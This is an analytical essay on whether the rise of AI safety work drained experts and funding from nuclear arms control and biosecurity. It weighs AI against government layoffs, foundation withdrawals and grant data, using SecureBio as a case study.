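That autumn, Democratic members of Congress asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio which of his remaining officials had negotiated with Russia or China. Their letter, which Representative John Garamendi's office published, cites reports that the department had lost senior experts in nuclear testing, verification and chemical weapons. The letter does not say how many experts left, and the members asked Rubio for the numbers.

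None of these accounts mentions AI. That isn't conclusive, because people protesting against layoffs have little reason to discuss colleagues who left for better-paid work. But while the closed offices are direct evidence of harm, no nuclear institution is known to have closed a programme or failed to fill a senior post because its staff had gone to AI companies.

The effect of the layoffs on policy is less certain. In *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price*, Newhouse (2026) reports that former officials think the cuts hurt the American response to the crisis in Iran. They may be right, but diplomacy with Iran often went badly when the State Department was fully staffed.

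### The official case for a leaner department

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary who runs the division, defended the changes before a Senate committee in March. In his testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), he describes the old department as slow and says its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, which the reorganisation merged, were "often at odds". He also argues that New START was no longer in the national interest because it left out China's weapons and Russia's shorter-range ones.

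DiNanno says that in roughly its first six months, the merged bureau brought one civilian nuclear cooperation agreement into force, finished negotiating five more, and sent over 100 diplomatic messages to stop shipments that could have helped build illicit missiles. This is useful nonproliferation work and suggests that the bureau still functions, but it doesn't show that the bureau could negotiate a treaty. DiNanno reported "significant progress" in talks with other nuclear powers, yet in December Kimball wrote that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China.

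Fortune (2025) reported that Rubio defended the cuts by saying the department was eliminating positions rather than people, and that some of the posts were empty or about to be. Planned cuts are therefore not necessarily dismissals, but about 1,350 people did lose their jobs.

Schwartz and Wier make a better case for the merger. They say foreigners, and even other American appointees, had trouble understanding why the two bureaus were separate, since both dealt with parts of the same problems. In their view, the real obstacle to arms control is that Russia and China aren't interested, and the department's support for its specialists matters much more than how it organizes them. They defended the new structure but worried about the staff cuts. They seem right to separate the two issues. A single bureau with experienced staff could manage well, but the department dismissed experts at the same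 time as it merged the bureaus.

The reorganisation is also the closest thing to evidence that AI took government resources from arms control. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) announced a new Bureau of Emerging Threats in the same plan that merged the two older bureaus. DiNanno says the new bureau leads the department's work on AI threats to national security. But it also covers cyberspace, outer space, quantum computing and undersea cables, and neither document shows disarmament posts moving into it. The merged bureau was to have 13 offices, three of them handling arms control, verification and the protection of allies.

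### Less money and nobody to negotiate with

The clearest loss outside government was the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal in 2024, which removed enough money to fund about 90 posts. The Arms Control Association describes a much longer decline in funding, in which many of the foundations that built up independent expertise in the 1980s and 1990s have reduced their support or left the field.

Some money has come back. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York launched a group of funders that aimed to give out an additional $10.2 million over two years. At the same guessed cost of $150,000 a post:

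$5.1 million a year ÷ $150,000 = 34 posts

That would replace a little over a third of what MacArthur had provided, although the group hoped to raise more.

Specialists have also had less to do. The Biden administration held three meetings with Russia on strategic stability, then broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine. American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China didn't follow up because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2024 there were no treaty negotiations for an analyst to join, so it would be misleading to say that one who took up AI that year had been drawn away from treaty work.

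Her departure would also appear to do little harm until an inspection was due. A field with no inspections to run can lose an inspector without leaving much work undone, so a measure of the drain taken in 2024 would show almost no loss.

### AI's share of the loss

The drain measure can give a rough comparison, though most of the inputs are guesses. For AI, the inputs are the high estimate of 36 specialists in AI governance and the assumptions that all of them came from arms control or nuclear policy, that half would otherwise have stayed, that 40% of their work goes undone, and that none still helps the old field.

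36 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 7 person-years a year

The State Department planned to dismiss 1,873 people across all divisions but dismissed about 1,350. If each division's cuts shrank by the same proportion, DiNanno's division lost about 100 people instead of the planned 141. The table is based on the assumptions that half of those 100 worked on arms control or nonproliferation, that all of them would have stayed without the layoffs, and that half their work now goes undone. It treats the lost foundation posts in the same way, after subtracting the 34 that the new money could pay for.

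| Cause | People or posts | Would have stayed | Work undone | Person-years lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into AI, high estimate | 36 | 50% | 40% | 7 |
| State Department layoffs | 50 | 100% | 50% | 25 |
| MacArthur's withdrawal, less new money | 56 | 100% | 50% | 28 |

Different guesses would change every row. But for losses to AI to match those from the layoffs alone, with the same shares as in the first row, about 125 specialists would have had to move. That is a quarter of the 500 people in the informal tally of AI governance. A number that high can't be ruled out, because the tally left out some of the most likely employers, but nothing in the fellowship lists or staff biographies suggests it.

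The table may also exaggerate AI's role. It compares moves into AI anywhere in the world with losses at one American department and one foundation, and it omits other losses, such as the Energy Department layoffs in early 2025. Marina Favaro's is the only well-documented full move out of arms control research since 2022.

Nuclear work could also have lost time from staff who kept their nuclear jobs and took on AI as well. If each of the eleven people at the James Martin Center who worked on AI in 2023 gave it one day a week, they would have spent a total of 2.2 person-years on it that year. Some of that time went on topics a nonproliferation centre would want to cover anyway.

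### Drawn away or already displaced?

An AI company draws a verification expert away from arms control when it hires one who resigns from a think tank to join it, but not when it hires one whom the State Department had already dismissed in July 2025.

An AI job may even preserve some of a displaced arms control expert's skills. If he works on how inspectors could check a data centre, he will keep practising skills that a nuclear negotiation needs, such as drafting definitions and bargaining over access. He would keep up far fewer of them by reviewing suspicious chatbot conversations. In either job he would gradually lose touch with his Russian counterparts.

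Nobody seems to have traced where the dismissed staff went, so the number now working on AI is unknown. The 104 people whom the department expected to leave voluntarily are even harder to classify. Some may have had better offers, and others may have resigned because they expected to be dismissed.

It matters whether these people can come back. Newhouse describes a bill that would let foreign service officers who were forced out rejoin without retaking the entrance exam. Civil servants, who made up about four-fifths of those dismissed in July 2025, would need another way to return.

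AI companies pay much more than the government can, which could make displaced experts less likely to return. If the United States assembles a team for the dialogue announced in Shenzhen and a displaced expert declines to join because he'd have to take a large pay cut, AI would be partly responsible for a loss that began with a layoff. This is probably the most serious way the movement could hurt arms control, but it hasn't had a chance to happen yet. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) argues that progress will take sustained dialogue among diplomatic, political and military experts. Recruiting them would be the first real test of how many are still available.

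### What the nuclear field has gained

AI has helped nuclear organisations make their case to funders, though it's hard to say how much money this has raised. When the Carnegie Corporation announced its new grants, James McKeon told Axios that "emerging technologies" were complicating nuclear threats. Kimball welcomed the money mainly as a way to preserve expertise outside a shrinking government.

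Some new people are also entering arms control. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino 2025) describes the first class of Future Arms Control Experts, a CSIS programme. Its 20 fellows split into groups of four, and each group studied one treaty with help from people who had worked on it. Cortino's group studied the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed warheads but had no verification. Little had been written about the treaty, so they interviewed people connected with the negotiations, many of them still active or semi-retired. The fellows thereby gained knowledge that would otherwise be lost when those people retire.

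The programme wasn't a product of the AI boom, but Cortino left it thinking that AI in nuclear command was the most important risk to tackle now. This isn't surprising, since he works on nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit with a project on that risk. Still, AI gave him another reason to want arms control treaties.

The institute also runs a programme that gives mid-career national security professionals hands-on technical training in AI. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes the first class's week in the San Francisco Bay Area and says nuclear policymakers and AI developers urgently need to understand each other's work. The training could help nuclear specialists deal with AI in their current jobs, but the contacts they make in Silicon Valley could also help some of them leave for new ones.

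There is no well-documented case of a specialist moving into AI and then returning to nuclear work. People do return from other jobs, as Samantha Neakrase did when she rejoined the Nuclear Threat Initiative in mid-2024 after three years at the National Nuclear Security Administration. The movement into AI is only a few years old, so it may be too early to expect similar returns from AI companies.

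AI has also given nuclear diplomats something to discuss. A week before the Shenzhen summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were considering a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The Arms Control Association's account of the summit mentions no such commitment, though it lists other subjects on which the presidents agreed, including oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court.

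### Is AI crowding out nuclear risk?

Shaw, Herzog and Potter, who welcome AI's arrival in the field and helped start a series of conferences on AI and weapons of mass destruction, warn that nuclear and biological arms control can "disappear inside larger conversations" about AI safety and innovation. They propose a separate forum for the nuclear and biological dangers, which they say should strengthen the existing treaties rather than bypass them. Shaw and colleagues plan a second conference for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research as a partner, and report that several leading AI companies and some governments support continuing.

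The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* draws on practitioners from nuclear security, nonproliferation and disarmament to help AI companies understand nuclear threats. The benefit to the nuclear field is less obvious, unless the companies also change how they release their models.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that researchers and policymakers are so preoccupied with AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. Its example is a study from King's College London in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The press covered the study widely, but that attention probably does little to help someone trying to get inspectors back into Russian missile bases. The criticism also applies to nuclear institutions, since much of what they publish on AI is about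 launch decisions.

Young people's attention may matter more in the long run. Scientists who built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945. In 2026 its fellowship in AI safety policy drew 3,700 applicants, according to its announcement, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Most of them may never have considered nuclear policy, so the figure doesn't show that nuclear work lost anyone. But if even 1% would otherwise have tried to enter nuclear policy, that is 37 people, more than the first class of Future Arms Control Experts.

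Frazier (2026) raises a similar worry about universities in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, arguing that AI companies are drawing away the professors and students whose expertise society needs to govern what those companies build. Nuclear policy differs in that it was already losing posts before the AI companies began hiring. A graduate who chooses AI in 2026 may be turning down a nuclear career, or may have looked for a nuclear job and found none. Comparing the number of applications to nuclear fellowships with the number of entry-level nuclear jobs each year since 2022 would help show which is more common.

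## Did the movement weaken biosecurity?

Biosecurity has probably gained more than it has lost from the growth of AI work, although parts of the field are short of people. Unlike arms control specialists, biosecurity specialists can take up AI without leaving their subject. A virologist who tests whether a chatbot would help someone make a virus is still trying to prevent a biological attack, whereas a missile inspector who starts counting chips in data centres has stopped checking missiles.

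One area of biosecurity can still lose people when they move to another. Before Jasper Götting joined SecureBio to test AI models, he was a research fellow at Convergent Research. According to his MATS profile, he worked there on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. He stayed in biosecurity, but his move left one fewer researcher working on clean air until someone replaced him.

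### Tasks that gained from AI

Threat assessment, in which experts estimate who might cause biological harm and how, has clearly grown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced general forecasters estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change it. The institute calls it the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. Concern about AI prompted the study, but an estimate of the underlying risk is also useful for deciding how many masks to stockpile.

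AI has made screening DNA orders more urgent and more difficult. Suppliers mostly compare each order with known dangerous sequences. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* said that AI design tools would eventually make this check too easy to evade, so screeners would need software to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. The same expert thought ChatGPT posed no threat. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists roundtable considered screening one of the most practical defences, because it can stop an attacker no matter which AI model gave the advice.

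Screening has made progress since 2022, including the US policy of November 2026. But testing AI models requires some of the people who work on screening, such as SecureBio's Andrew Liu.

AI is an even bigger reason for rules on hazardous biological data. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for restricting access to a narrow range of data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. They are most worried about datasets that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, because an AI model could learn from them how to design a more dangerous virus. Legitimate researchers would still have access, and most biological data would stay open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who helped write the framework, says some AI developers already leave virus data out of their training sets but have had to guess which data matter. Biosecurity experts who work on this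 problem are doing new and useful work, though it takes time they could have spent on older problems.

### Tasks that may have gone short

In *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*, an October 2024 summary by 80,000 Hours, several experts said that protective equipment was already badly neglected. They said that existing equipment often fits poorly and doesn't work well against highly transmissible diseases. The summary doesn't attribute these problems to AI.

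Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the field's main funders, has since made protective equipment a priority. In spring 2026, its *Request for Proposals* listed masks and clean air among its core interests, alongside safeguards for AI. The funder had already supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling protective equipment for critical workers. This makes it hard to argue that AI pushed protective equipment aside.

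Disease surveillance researchers have a stronger case for complaint. In the same request, Coefficient Giving placed early warning by genetic sequencing outside its core priorities, along with rapid diagnostic tests, germicidal ultraviolet light, and adaptable vaccines and drugs, and said it was much less likely to fund such projects. These researchers might reasonably feel crowded out by the AI tests on the preferred list. But masks and air filters were also on that list, so the funder wasn't simply choosing AI over everything else.

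Governments sometimes pay for surveillance and vaccines through AI programmes. Britain is putting $134 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines (Moon, 2026, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*). An immunologist who joined it would have an AI organisation on her CV but might still be developing vaccines.

Laboratory safety has its own problems, particularly the number of biosafety officers close to retirement. None of the documented moves into AI involves a biosafety officer. AI companies probably have little use for people whose main skill is running a high-containment laboratory safely, although they might want a few to judge whether a model's laboratory advice is realistic.

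Treaty work on biological weapons is harder to judge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) works on both these treaties and AI. NTI's page *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* lists six recent publications and blog posts connected with Yassif, who headed its biological programme until the end of 2025. Four are about AI and biology, and two are about the Biological Weapons Convention. This suggests AI had become a large part of the programme's output. But six items are too few to show a decline in treaty work, and one of the two on the convention was a full paper on how states could be more open about their biological research.

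Some NTI staff now have broader portfolios. NTI's *Greg Butchello* describes a programme officer who supports an international forum on AI and biology and runs a yearly biosecurity competition for people early in their careers. Without the forum, he might have more time for other projects, or NTI might have less money to employ him.

OpenAI has given NTI a grant for a project on sharing information about AI-related biological risks across borders. It was one of 14 grants worth $1 million in total, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. The average grant would be about $71,000, which would fund roughly half a post for a year if our guess of $150,000 per post is right. A grant of that size is unlikely to have redirected NTI's whole biological programme.

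### What biosecurity specialists say

The most direct testimony that biosecurity lost people to AI comes from one of the anonymous experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours. The expert gave no names or numbers, but knew several people who had moved entirely to AI in the previous year, and said that losing so many capable people "might be a mistake if it lasts". The interviews took place about a year before publication, so these moves probably happened in 2022 or 2023.

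The same expert also thought that more biosecurity specialists should turn their attention to AI. This is compatible with the expert's worry about people who had left biosecurity altogether, because specialists can study how AI changes biological risks while staying in the field.

Other interviewees thought AI had helped. One said that governments had become more interested in biological risks and that there was a policy opportunity. Another hadn't changed priorities much but felt "renewed urgency" about controlling access to biological materials and preparing for outbreaks.

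A third had heard for 20 years that each new technology would let anyone become a bioterrorist, and found the discussion of AI too alarmist. That suspicion was reasonable in 2023, but it is less convincing now that models outscore virologists on SecureBio's test.

At the 2025 roundtable, several participants said that monitoring and incident response were underdeveloped, and they wanted better preparation because safeguards on AI models could fail. The Federation of American Scientists drew five policy options from the meeting. Four concerned AI and the fifth was DNA screening, so none was mainly about detecting outbreaks or stockpiling equipment. This isn't surprising for a meeting about AI and biology, but it shows how an AI agenda can leave out something the biosecurity experts there had asked for.

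*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026), a Harvard report, is better balanced. About 27 pages of its prevention chapter cover AI models, AI tools and biological data, while its chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source, responding and recovering take up 87 pages. Some of those 87 pages also discuss AI, but as a tool for defence.

In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity staff, argued in *Ajeya's Quick takes* that a number of generalists should leave AI safety for biosecurity. She estimated that AI had a 20–30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, compared with 1–3% for biology, but she thought biosecurity had fewer people and more straightforward work.

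Cotra relied partly on a colleague's estimates and said biosecurity wasn't her speciality. But her argument suggests a loss of generalists, which wouldn't show up in a count of virologists. She meant people who are good at operations, research and writing. They could, for example, set up an organisation to stockpile masks.

A year later, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) described the same problem in *Biosecurity Strategy*, an essay on the blog of the training provider BlueDot. They write that the measures needed to reduce biological risks exist but the teams to research and deploy them do not. Even if they are right, the shortage doesn't show that people left for AI, because a field that needs to grow quickly can run short of people without losing any.

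### More money for both fields

Philanthropic money for biosecurity has grown quickly alongside money for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the following totals, from which it is possible to work out biosecurity's share:

| Coefficient Giving's grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
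| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity's share of the two | 15% | 16% | About 13% |

The 2026 share compares part of a year's biosecurity grants with a forecast for AI, so it is probably a little too low. Even so, biosecurity's total has grown fivefold while its share has barely changed. If AI were taking this funder's money from biosecurity, the biosecurity total should have fallen, or at least stopped growing.

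The totals don't show how much of the biosecurity money paid for work on AI. But Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists several grants for other work, including about $755,000 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria and $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group.

Coefficient Giving now says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. This makes losing biosecurity staff to AI more serious than it was when money was scarce. A biosecurity group that can't afford a project loses little if a suitable manager takes an AI job, but a group with a grant and no manager may have to delay the work.

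Some of the new money comes from the AI industry and its foundations. In March 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on several programmes, including biosecurity (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Its biosecurity plans cover natural outbreaks as well as those involving AI. The AI Safety Fund, whose new grants the Frontier Model Forum announced, has also supported work at the California Institute of Technology on detecting proteins that imitate known biological threats.

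### SecureBio before and after AI

SecureBio is a useful test case because it worked on other biological defences before it had a large AI team. It had eight employees in 2023, according to a copy of its tax return published by Intellispect. The return describes three projects, none about AI. American nonprofits are required to describe only their three largest programmes on this form, so a small AI project could be missing.

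SecureBio lists its more recent work on its website. The changes look like this:

| Work | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Released an early version of its free software | Now run by an independent Swiss foundation |
| Disease detection | Tested wastewater from an airport and a large treatment plant | Active and growing |
| Far-UVC | Published a safety paper and ended its work | No active work |
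| AI and biological risks | Not among the three projects on the tax return | Active, after tripling its staff in 2025 |

SecureBio has added AI and dropped two of its three earlier subjects, DNA screening and far-UVC, but AI doesn't appear to have displaced them. DNA screening continued in a separate organisation. SecureBio designed a clinical study of far-UVC but decided in 2023 that it didn't have the resources to carry it out. It made that decision before recruiting Seth Donoughe and Götting to build up its AI work. SecureBio could have used later funding to return to far-UVC, so AI may have affected its choice not to restart, but AI didn't cause the original decision.

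SecureBio's work on disease detection has grown at the same time as its work on AI. The detection project started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2021 and later moved to SecureBio, which said in March 2026 that it had two major areas of work, detection and AI. The detection team looks for genetic material from any pathogen in wastewater and nasal swabs, rather than checking only for known diseases. By November 2025 it was sampling wastewater at 31 sites in 19 cities.

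Its grants have grown too. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) records a $3.43 million grant for the project in February 2025. In August 2026 SecureBio announced $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, about five times as much. The team plans to use the money to get usable results three days after collecting a sample instead of fourteen, and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

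According to the announcement, the team's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but was running well below that because of the cost of flow cells (the parts of a sequencing machine that hold the DNA) and other supplies. Money limited the work more than a shortage of scientists did, so hiring back a virologist from the AI team wouldn't have solved the problem.

AI may even have made it easier to raise that money. When SecureBio explained why early detection had become urgent, it cited its own finding that leading models now outscored every human expert it had tested. The two teams also built a tool together, which Mueller and Donoughe say uses AI to pick out the suspicious genetic sequences that most need a human expert's attention.

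SecureBio doesn't seem to publish yearly staff numbers for each team, so it isn't possible to check whether detection grew more slowly than it would have without AI. But it has recruited from outside biology. Evan Fields, a senior research scientist in the detection team, used to run data science and engineering at a transport startup. He now also mentors trainees in pathogen detection at MATS, so an AI safety training programme is helping to train people for disease surveillance.

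Relying on this money carries a risk. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models, while a foundation with a large stake in OpenAI pays for much of its detection work. SecureBio gives the two teams separate leaders and budgets, and says the grant puts no limits on what either can publish. Those are sensible protections, but SecureBio's leaders would still know that a very critical report might make the next grant less likely.

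### Cuts and the end of pandemic funding

Government funding cuts have weakened biosecurity far more than any known movement of staff into AI. In March 2025 the US health department moved to take back about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly from state and local health bodies, but a court blocked part of this. Later that year the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew about $500 million from the development of mRNA vaccines against respiratory viruses. That $500 million is more than three times what Coefficient Giving has given to all of biosecurity so far in 2026.

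The government has lost staff too. The American agency that deals with animal and plant diseases had lost about 1,377 people, roughly 16% of its workforce, by mid-2025, while bird flu was spreading in dairy cattle. That is about nine times as many people as would have left biosecurity if all 147 fellows in the last five Johns Hopkins biosecurity classes had moved into AI. Most of the agency's staff weren't biosecurity specialists in the narrow sense, but disease surveillance depends on people who visit farms and test animals.

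For 2026, the Trump administration proposed halving the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and cutting the budget of the agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs by about 36%. Congress limited the damage by rejecting nearly all of these cuts. Still, a researcher whose employer's budget is threatened every year may look for a job in AI even if her current job is not cut. If she left, AI would be only part of the reason.

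AI's effect on attention could last longer than its effect on staffing, because biosecurity funding tends to follow the latest scare. American spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, after someone sent anthrax through the post. Much of the new money went on anthrax. Congressional investigators found in 2021 that a single anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half the national emergency stockpile's budget for a decade. Fear of AI could narrow spending in the same way if funders paid only for tests of chatbots. So far they have also paid for masks and wastewater sequencing, which would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.
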